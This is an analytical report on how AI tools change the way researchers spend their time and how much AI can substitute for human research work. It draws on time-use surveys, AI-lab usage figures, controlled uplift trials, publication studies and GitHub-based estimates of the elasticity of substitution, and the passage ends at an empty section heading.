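The US rules on research with people grew out of abuses. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. A national commission set up after the study became public wrote the Belmont Report in 1979, which still strongly influences the current system, according to HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects ('Common Rule')*. The report's principles are respect for persons, doing good while avoiding harm, and justice. An AI system that predicted side effects perfectly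 would help researchers avoid harm, but it would not give patients a say in whether to take the risk, which is the purpose of informed consent.

Accountability is another reason to require a human decision. The FDA can bar investigators from running trials if they repeatedly or deliberately break the rules or submit false information. A doctor who could be barred has a strong reason to be careful, and a harmed patient knows whom to hold responsible. Nobody can punish an AI model in the same way, although a law could make its developer or the hospital liable for its mistakes.

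Accountability works only if the person can judge what they are signing. A study director who receives ten times as many AI-written reports and spends a tenth as long on each can still be blamed for an error, but is less likely to catch it. The rules still act as a deterrent, but are much less useful as a check. A minimum time for each review would prevent this, but sign-off would then limit the amount of research even more.

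Patients can also die while a drug awaits approval. Median survival with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is about two to four years after diagnosis, so at least half of the people diagnosed in September 2026 will probably die before rentosertib's planned approval in September 2030. Earlier access could help some of them if the drug works, but the delay will protect patients if it turns out to be useless or harmful. Whether a faster process saves lives depends on how many more useless or harmful drugs it would let through.

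Some reforms have removed duplicated work while keeping the human decision. According to Advarra, a commercial ethics-review company, the revised Common Rule no longer requires continuing review of minimal-risk studies, and since 2020 a single ethics board has reviewed most federally funded multi-site US studies. With the review times assumed earlier, 50 separate boards would spend 583 hours of members' time on a 50-site trial, while a single board would spend fewer than 12. This saves far more time than the AI summaries would, but it also removes independent checks, so one board can miss a problem that another would have noticed.

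In June 2025, the FDA announced a voucher that aims to cut its final review of drugs that serve national priorities from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. Companies submit parts of the application early, and a group of senior staff reviews the application together. If a regulator reviewed rentosertib in two months instead of six, patients would get the drug 44 months after the trial began instead of 48.

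## How AI has changed what scientists spend their time on

Applying for approvals is one of many jobs that take scientists' time away from research. In *Unequal Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020), Myers, Tham and colleagues found that principal investigators in the US and Europe worked an average of 61 hours a week before the pandemic. Those hours included teaching, fundraising and administration, so much of the week would stay the same even if AI did most of the research.

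### A professor's week before AI

Ziker and colleagues asked 30 professors at Boise State University in Idaho to recount what they had done the day before, and repeated the interviews over two weeks. According to *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo academicus* (2014), these professors also worked about 61 hours a week. On weekdays they divided their time roughly as follows:

| Activity | Share of weekday work |
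|---|---|
| Teaching, preparing classes and grading | 35% |
| Meetings | 17% |
| Email | 13% |
| Research and writing papers | 5% |
| Everything else | 30% |

The study was small, and professors at the leading research universities teach less but have more grants to manage. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and federal agencies, surveyed more than 11,000 investigators for its *2018 Faculty Workload Survey*. They estimated that 44 percent of their time on federally funded research went to meeting requirements, such as writing proposals and reports, and the rest to the research itself. In *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) found that a proposal took its principal investigator an average of 116 hours, or almost two 61-hour weeks.

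Suppose a professor works 61 hours and spends 40 percent of them on federally funded research. The 40 percent is an assumption, but the split within that research time comes from the workload survey.

| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Active research | 13.6 |
| Proposals, reports and other requirements | 10.8 |
| Teaching and everything else | 36.6 |

AI that did 90 percent of a professor's active research would free about 12 hours, a fifth of the week. If it did all the research and all the paperwork, it would free only 40 percent of the week. But even if AI did all the paperwork and none of the research, a professor who spent the saved time on research would do 1.8 times as much of it.

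Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the hands-on work in many laboratories, and they usually have fewer meetings and grants than professors do. An estimate of how much of a laboratory's work is automated therefore has to count their hours too, because surveys of professors alone would understate the share of the work that is research.

### What academic scientists ask AI to do

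Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Both tasks are common to every field and need no laboratory equipment.

These tasks also take a limited part of the week. In a 2012 survey by the information scientist Carol Tenopir and colleagues, US academics reported reading about 22 articles a month at roughly half an hour each, or about 2.5 hours a week. With a perfect summariser, a scientist could save most of those hours, or could spend the same hours covering ten times as many papers. The count of messages can't show which happened.

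AI also has some influence on what scientists study. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a summary page for the study, reports that 68 percent of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were still exploring a field often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

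Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, on average. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This is some of the best evidence that checking AI's work takes up part of the time it saves. The figure is probably an undercount, because it misses checks made outside the chat, such as a chemist comparing an answer with a laboratory notebook. But some follow-ups are part of any conversation and would have happened with a human assistant too.

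The study's survey is much weaker evidence. Nearly all of its 250 respondents expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner, but as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out, they were answering a hypothetical question about a discovery that would take ten years without AI. All of them had also signed up for a research version of ChatGPT, and all three of the study's authors have ties to OpenAI.

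### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's own researchers have changed how they work much faster than academics have. By June 2026, the median user in the company's research department was using 56 times as much AI as in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The company's reports of September and November give the following figures:

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
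|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's use of agents, at list prices | over $600 a day | $2,400 a day |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour days | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |

The typical researcher's AI spending therefore roughly quadrupled in about two months. Use is very uneven. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day, over ten times as much as the median. By the November report, the largest bills had reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A few people who keep many agents busy can raise the average a lot while most of their colleagues work much as before. But heavy use is no longer rare. The Rundown AI reports that for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

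eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure of more than three days of agent time for every day of human work is only running time, added up over all the agents, including those that other agents started. Journalists have sometimes treated these figures as output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the three days as research output.

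Spending does not measure output either, and it depends on prices. If researchers switched to a model that cost twice as much per word, their bills would double without any change in the work.

The company's November survey of 101 staff comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth. The median respondent said they would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents would do as well as a team of ten, each of the six counts as about 1.7 effective researchers. This is far below what the figure of 5.7 agent-workdays might lead one to expect. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and 1.7 may be too high because a team would probably choose to lose its least productive members. Three months is also too short for a team to feel the loss of the ideas its former colleagues would have had.

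### Why more experiments need not mean more research

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number had risen along with the use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the same period.

Suppose a researcher has enough computing power for ten experiments a month. If the company doubles its machines and keeps the same staff, the researcher can run twenty experiments of the same size without help from AI, or ten that are twice as large, in which case the number of experiments would not rise. AI agents could also raise the number by making it easy to launch many tiny tests, most of which a more patient researcher would have skipped.

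To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to compare researchers who had the same computing budget but used agents to different degrees. That comparison would still be misleading if the company's best researchers were also the first to adopt agents. Randomly giving some teams early access to a new model would solve this problem, though a company hurrying to release its next system may not want to make the other teams wait.

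The November report sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include researchers' use of agents and how they spend their time. The outputs include lines of code changed, research experiments, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Only the index measures whether the models got better. Code and experiments are intermediate products, and someone still has to learn something from them.

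The company's September report also describes a fall in requests for technical help, which is better evidence of how people spend their time. When a researcher asks an agent a question, the colleague who used to answer it saves time. One team stopped holding help sessions and used the time to improve its systems in other ways. This is a clear case, though from a single team, of people moving from a task that AI took over to one it had not. Researchers still handed over very little high-level planning to AI.

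### What Anthropic's code implies about its researchers' hours

Code can reveal something about time if we also know how it contributes to research. METR (2026) used this idea to interpret a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The calculation divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that researchers allocate their hours in the way that produces the most research. AI speeds up an hour of coding by a factor g and does not help with anything else. If coding used to take a share β of the time, each researcher's output rises by a factor of:

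U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

The share of the time that goes on coding afterwards is:

β g^(σ−1) / [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]

At σ = 1, output rises by a factor of g^β and the shares stay the same. The table shows what an eightfold rise in total code requires if coding used to take half of the time.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up of an hour's coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
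|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The estimate of research output hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, because the extra code could come from either a large speed-up in coding or a large shift of time towards it, and if one was large, the other must have been small. The estimated shares of time, however, depend heavily on σ. If coding and other work are complements, Anthropic's researchers must have moved most of their coding hours to other tasks, so a record of their working hours would show how strongly the remaining work limits them. With σ near zero, code could at most double, because researchers would write only as much as the rest of the project could use. The eightfold rise in code is therefore evidence against extremely strong bottlenecks.

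The note's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI-written programs tend to be longer, and some of the extra code has little value. If half of the new code added nothing, useful code would have risen fourfold and research output would have doubled at σ = 1. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is best for research because working with agents is fun. Others at METR disagree with the note's conclusion that output per researcher more than doubled.

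Older figures from Google point to a smaller effect. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, estimated that AI had raised the company's engineering speed by about 10 percent. At the time, AI was generating more than 30 percent of the company's new code. The models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between the two numbers reflects how much time engineers spend on work other than writing code.

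Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used a private version of the same document to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic measured the models' progress instead of the staff's activity. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. That explanation remains open for OpenAI's experiments. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate that progress became about twice as fast is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to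 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

### Trials that time people with and without AI

A controlled trial avoids most of these problems, because the same people do some tasks with AI and others without it. In early 2025, METR ran a well-known trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

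METR's recordings of the developers' screens show that they spent less time writing code and searching for information when they could use AI. But writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the output took up more time than this saved. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

The 19 percent figure is now dated because it comes from a trial of early 2025 models, used by developers who mostly had little practice with the tool. METR began a follow-up with newer models later in 2025 and published the first results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less. Neither difference was statistically significant.

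Both estimates are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI presumably helped most with those tasks. Time had also become hard to measure, because a developer who starts three agents, answers email and comes back an hour later has spent only part of that hour on the task.

METR has since run a study in which every participant had AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a language model (trains it a little further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

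This design counts only the time that people spend actively working, so it can handle agents that run on their own. Participants also can't hold back their favourite tasks. But because it compares two AI models, it can't measure how long the task would take a person working alone. Making a program faster is also an ideal task for an AI model, since a timer shows at once whether a change worked. The 1.8 comes from a pilot on one task and is weak evidence about research without such a quick measure of success.

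The gap between what developers in the first trial believed and what METR measured also makes surveys harder to trust. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report partly for this reason, and also for the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what a person's team or leadership would consider valuable. The two can differ widely. A biologist who uses AI to make a figure in ten minutes instead of three hours gains a lot of speed, but little value if a rough sketch would have done.

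### More papers on fewer topics

Outside AI companies, the longest record of how scientists spend their time is their publications. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from the machine learning of the 1980s and 1990s to recent chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

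Some of this difference may come from which scientists adopt AI. Those with large laboratories, good computing facilities and ambitious students are more likely to adopt it, and would publish more papers even without it. Across science as a whole, research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6 percent narrower than other research, and scientists who worked on it engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

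A likely reason is that AI methods need data, which draws scientists towards questions that already have large datasets and away from those that would first require years of collecting samples. If so, scientists spend at least some of the time AI saves them on more projects that already suit AI. This raises their output but does little for the hardest remaining tasks.

Language models have a similar effect on the number of papers. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied about two million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to detect when an author had started writing with a language model, and compared these adopters with similar authors who had not. Adopters then posted about a third more papers on the main server for physics and computer science, and over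 50% more on the servers for biology and the social sciences. The effect was largest for scientists who were probably not native English speakers.

Writing may have been the bottleneck for these scientists, and AI removed it. But the study also found that polished writing had become a poor sign of quality. Before language models, papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Editors and referees therefore read more papers and can tell less about each one's quality from a quick look. Some of the time that authors save becomes work for other scientists, which counts of papers per author don't include.

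### Structural biologists after AlphaFold

AlphaFold shows what happens when AI takes over one well-defined, slow task. Determining a protein's shape used to take months or years in the laboratory. After AlphaFold 2's predictions became freely available in 2021, structural biologists might have been expected to do fewer experiments.

Researchers who use AlphaFold 2 seem to do more experimental work. In a 2025 analysis funded by Google DeepMind, the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found that they submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures to public databases. These structures also tended to be less like those already known.

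When biologists scatter X-rays off a protein crystal, the detector does not record all the information they need to work out the protein's shape. They often fill the gap with a model of a similar protein. When no similar structure was known, they used to have to make extra crystals containing heavy atoms. Now they can often skip that difficult step by starting from AlphaFold's prediction, which they then confirm or correct against the X-ray data.

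AlphaFold is the clearest example of scientists spending the time AI saved them on harder problems. They could switch easily because the harder problems needed the same skills and equipment. The comparison has the usual weakness that more active laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold sooner, and a 40 percent rise in structures need not mean a 40 percent rise in useful biology.

### Corporate research teams

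*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In a one-day workshop, they worked on real product problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist. The experimenters randomly gave half the individuals and half the pairs access to a GPT-4 model.

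Expert judges rated the solutions of individuals using AI about as highly as those of pairs working without it. Individuals using AI also finished 16 percent faster than individuals who didn't. When they worked without AI, researchers proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used it.

If one person with AI can replace a pair, the other person has a full working day free. The result applies to an early stage of product development, when people write proposals and don't yet have to make a working product. The experiment lasted only a day, so it shows how much time AI can free but not how employees would use it.

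In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disavowed a paper that many people had thought showed how AI changes scientists' work. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student there, had posted the paper, which was about a materials laboratory, in 2024, and economists, journalists and policymakers cited it widely. MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its results therefore can't be used as evidence, but reviews of AI in science from 2024 and early 2025 often rely on them, so those reviews' conclusions about laboratories need checking.

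### Where the saved time goes

The largest trial to track people's working time after they got AI involved office workers, not scientists. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues randomly gave some of 7,137 employees at 66 companies an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. After a few months, those who used it spent two hours less on email each week and did less work outside normal hours. They did not spend noticeably more time on any other kind of task, and the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work they did.

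At other companies, working hours have instead risen. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a University of California, Berkeley, study of a US technology company. Employees there took on more tasks and worked longer after adopting AI, although nobody had told them to use it. A report by the software company Multitudes covered more than 500 developers. They completed 27 percent more code changes, but also submitted 20 percent more work outside their normal hours. The report doesn't establish that AI caused these increases, and interviews suggested that employers had simply begun to expect more.

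AI can draw people away from the work that limits a project. Scientific American also reports that open-source developers with AI shifted time from reviewing other people's contributions to writing code. AI had made writing code easier, but reviewing remained slow. People who choose quick and enjoyable tasks may leave the bottleneck in place, a risk that Gans described for scientists who like programming.

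The strongest evidence is that scientists take on more projects. Both publication studies found more papers per author, and OpenAI's researchers run more experiments. Follow-up requests from ChatGPT's academic users show that checking also takes some of the time, but nobody has measured how many hours it takes in a typical laboratory. There is weaker evidence that people move to the remaining bottlenecks, mainly from structural biologists and one support team at OpenAI, who could use their existing skills on the next problem.

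Using the time AI saves to start more projects can be worthwhile. Each new project has its own slow steps, so a laboratory spends some of the saved hours on the work that limits its progress. The gain is smaller if the laboratory chooses new projects mainly because AI can do most of the work.

In the laboratory with the 100-hour week, AI freed the 60 hours that used to go to analysis. If all 60 went to bench work, the laboratory would process 2.5 times as many samples. If instead 20 went to bench work, 20 to checking the AI's analyses, and 20 to writing proposals and additional papers about the same data, bench work would rise from 40 hours to 60. The laboratory would then process only 1.5 times as many samples as before.

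## Estimates of how far AI can stand in for the remaining human work

The factor of 1.5 assumes that no amount of analysis can make up for a missing assay, which means the elasticity of substitution, σ, is near zero. Forecasts depend heavily on σ. With 90 percent of the work automated, unlimited AI labour and people free to change tasks, each researcher can do the work of at most 21.5 researchers if σ is 0.25 and 100 if σ is 0.5. According to Tadepalli, nobody has estimated σ for AI and human labour in AI research. Existing estimates come from programming, AI companies' spending and the wider economy.

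### How to estimate σ

Economists usually estimate σ from prices. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will do more analyses per assay when assays become more expensive. In the standard model, if the cost of an assay doubles relative to that of an analysis, the number of analyses per assay rises by a factor of 2^σ, which is 1.2 at σ = 0.25, 2 at σ = 1 and 4 at σ = 2. Economists can therefore calculate σ from the observed changes in relative cost and in the number of analyses per assay.

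However, prices rarely change while everything else stays the same. If a new microscope arrives in the same year, the laboratory may change its mix of inputs because of the microscope, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that change to the price. Economists therefore look for price changes with an outside cause, such as a natural disaster. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) uses estimates of this kind for the goods that firms buy from one another. In one set of estimates, the elasticity is below 0.2, meaning that firms could barely replace one input with another.

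Another method measures how much a gain at an early stage of production raises the final output. If AI greatly increases the output of the early stage but the final output hardly rises, extra early work is a poor substitute for the later work. The most reliable method would be an experiment that randomly assigns teams different amounts of each input, but nobody has published one for research.

Any of these methods can fail for lack of data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates the elasticity between tasks at 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to 4.4, which is too wide to rule out much.

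### Programmers on GitHub

The most informative estimate for AI comes from software. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records several stages of their work. A developer changes lines of code in one or more files, saves related changes as a commit, and submits commits to a project as a pull request. From time to time, the project publishes a release, a numbered version for people to use.

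*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which spread from 2022, suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents, which arrived in early 2025, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, work on a task alone and submit a pull request when they finish.

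The study compares each developer's weekly activity before and after adopting a tool with that of a similar developer who never adopted it. People often try a new tool when they are already busy, so the comparison developer also had to have a pull request on the matching date, exactly one year before the adoption date. The study used the earlier date because many supposed non-users may have been using AI privately by the year of adoption. The table shows how much each generation of tools raised activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

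| Rise in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible |

When the effects of each generation of tools are added up, commits rise by about 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent with interactive agents as well, and 180 percent with all three generations. With all three, developers changed 17 times as many lines of code, but the number of projects rose by only about 50 percent and releases by about 30 percent. These totals combine different groups of people, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025.

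Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested the method on two products without AI. They judged that a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. After people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits showed a lasting rise of 23 percent. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but even if all of it came from people adopting tools at busy times, most of the 109 percent rise for interactive agents would remain. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect also rose sharply after the company released a better model, which suggests that the tool itself made a difference.

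### From fading gains to σ = 0.25

To turn these figures into an elasticity, Demirer, Musolff and Yang treat each stage as a combination of two inputs. One is the output of the stage before, and the other is the effort that goes into reviewing, coordinating and designing at the current stage. If the output of the previous stage is multiplied by G and effort stays the same, the output of the current stage is multiplied by:

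[θ G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−θ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives one percent more from the stage before. The calculation uses only the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. It assumes that θ and σ are the same at every stage. The best fit to the observed gains is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

With σ at 0.25, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and 0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25 is about 0.27. Raising this to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, so the model predicts a 54 percent rise in files, close to the observed 51 percent. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the prediction for commits, and each later step uses the previous prediction in the same way. For comparison, the last column shows the best fit with σ fixed at 1, for which θ is 0.44.

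| Rise with autocomplete | Observed | Model, σ = 0.25 | Model, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | starting point | starting point |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 69% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 26% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 2% |

The observed gains drop steeply between lines and files and then level off, which fits a low σ much better than a σ of 1. When σ is low, most of the gain disappears at the first step and the rest fades slowly, whereas at 1 the gain keeps shrinking at a steady rate and almost nothing reaches the final stage.

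This evidence depends heavily on the count of lines of code. If the same calculation starts from files instead, σ values of 0.25, 1 and 2 fit the remaining figures about equally well. Lines of code are also the least trustworthy measure in the chain, because a few enormous changes dominate the count and the comparison developers were changing far fewer lines than the adopters even before adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang argue that wordy AI code is not a problem here because people accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion. But developers may well accept repetitive code that they would not have bothered to type. If half of the extra lines were padding of this kind, σ = 0.5 would fit slightly better than 0.25. The study calls the exercise suggestive and does not claim to have identified the true production function.

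The value of 0.25 also doesn't come from the agents that most programmers now use. At the fitted values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent, yet interactive agents raised them by 20 percent. This is probably because agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. AI then does more of the work, which can raise output even if σ has not changed.

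### Objections to the GitHub estimate

Releases may lag behind code. For interactive agents, the effect on releases built up gradually, so it could still have been growing after 30 weeks. If so, the 20 percent figure is too low, but σ is not necessarily too low. If autocomplete had eventually raised releases by 20 percent instead of 10, the gains would level off even sooner after the first step, and the best fit would be a σ of about 0.2 with a higher θ.

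The number of releases is also a poor measure of their value. If one release now contains three times as many improvements as before, the count understates the gain. Data from app stores suggest that the count overstates it. New apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time for more apps, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang cannot tell which.

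Developers can also shift their time between stages, but the model holds their effort at the later stages fixed. If they spent the time they saved on reviewing code and preparing releases, this extra effort produced part of the observed gain, and σ is below 0.25. If they moved time from reviewing to writing code, as some open-source developers have done, the later stages received less effort than in the model, and σ is above 0.25.

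Real projects can return to earlier stages. A failed test sends a developer back to the code, and an early version may show that the whole idea was wrong. Faster coding lets a team repeat this loop more often, which may improve its decisions, and a one-way chain leaves out that effect. The figures for autonomous agents don't fit a simple chain either, since agents increased pull requests by twice as much as commits. Agents can submit pull requests themselves, so the gain doesn't have to come from earlier stages.

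Finally, the estimate is based on software projects, which differ from research because a programmer can publish a release whenever the program works well enough, while a biologist may do everything right and find that the compound has no effect. The data cover public projects and miss most of the software that companies write for themselves. The estimate is most relevant to research that is largely programming, such as AI research, and much less relevant to a drug project, where code is a small part of what the later stages need.

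### Computing power and researchers at AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, for example by designing the experiments more carefully. They applied the price method to 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

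If a company chooses the cheapest mix of the two, its computing power per employee should follow this equation:

ln(computing ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make computing and labour strong substitutes. At that value, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a company to use 28 percent more computing power per employee.

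But AI models also became much larger, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra experiments.

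The two versions give different values of σ because the price of a unit of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest models become a hundred times bigger, so a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Suppose the company also uses a hundred times as much computing power per researcher. That hundredfold rise in use, after a tenfold fall in price, implies σ = 2. But the number of full-size experiments per researcher hasn't changed, even though their price has risen tenfold, which implies σ = 0. Which value applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models.

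Neither result is reliable. If the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second version is more affected by a gap in the data. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing budget, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training each year. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments for the whole period, even though this number is one of the two inputs whose effect they are trying to estimate.

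The assumption could be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. Getting the ratio wrong would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

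Even a perfect version of this study would not measure the σ in the task model. The study's σ describes how well computers that run experiments and people who design them can substitute for each other, while the task model's σ describes how well AI's work can substitute for work that only people can do. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to the companies' research labour before 2025, so their data contain no cases of AI replacing a researcher. A σ of 2.58 would mean that a company with few computers could compensate by hiring more researchers, but not that a thousand AI analysts could compensate for a missing decision about what to study.

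### Values that models assume or borrow

Because there is no direct estimate, most models of AI and research take σ from elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 for their history of US business since 1950, and Benjamin Jones usually works with 0.5. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the world economy. GATE describes substitution with a parameter ρ, where σ equals 1/(1−ρ). The default ρ of −0.65 gives a σ of 0.61, and the permitted range of −5 to −0.2 gives 0.17 to 0.83.

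Tadepalli applies a value of σ from GATE to AI research, although GATE leaves out the automation of research. In GATE, the value describes how easily one kind of work replaces another across the whole economy. To allow for the uncertainty, he varies σ from 0 to 0.83 in his simulations. He notes that two other models of AI-driven growth use 0.67 and 0.5, and that the values in this literature draw on estimates of how easily capital, such as machines and buildings, replaces labour.

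Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour have a firmer basis. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between the two in US manufacturing, and Young's estimates run from 0.4 to 0.5. These figures concern conventional equipment, however, such as lathes, which replace labour in a very different way from a system that writes programs.

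Estimates of substitution between capital and labour may also be too high for the task model. When wages rise, a factory may buy a machine for a job that a worker used to do. This change is substitution in an estimate for capital and labour, but an increase in the automated share in the task model. Using such an estimate for σ and then raising the automated share separately counts the same gain twice.

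| Source | σ | What can replace what | Work and period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | 0.25 | More code for human effort at later stages | Public GitHub projects, autocomplete adopted in 2022 | Fit to fading gains |
| Whitfill and Wu, all computing | 2.58 | Research computing for staff | Four AI companies, 2014–2024 | Relative prices |
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | about 0 | Full-size experiments for staff | Four AI companies, 2014–2024 | Relative prices |
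| *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* | 1.17, very uncertain | One task for another | Jobs exposed to generative AI | Fit of a labour-market model |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | One task for another | US private business, 1950–2023 | Assumption |
| *GATE* | 0.61 | One labour task for another | World economy, projections | Default setting |
| Tadepalli | 0.61 | AI labour for human researchers | AI research, projections | Borrowed from GATE |
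| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | Capital for labour | US manufacturing, before generative AI | Estimate |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 | Capital for labour | Conventional capital, before generative AI | Estimate |

Most of the estimates in the table are below one, which supports treating research tasks as complements. However, they are not all independent, since several come from the same literature on capital and labour, and the range from 0.25 to 0.67 is wide enough to change a forecast completely. Only the GitHub estimate is based on observed final output after people started using AI.

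### Why σ may be higher over longer periods

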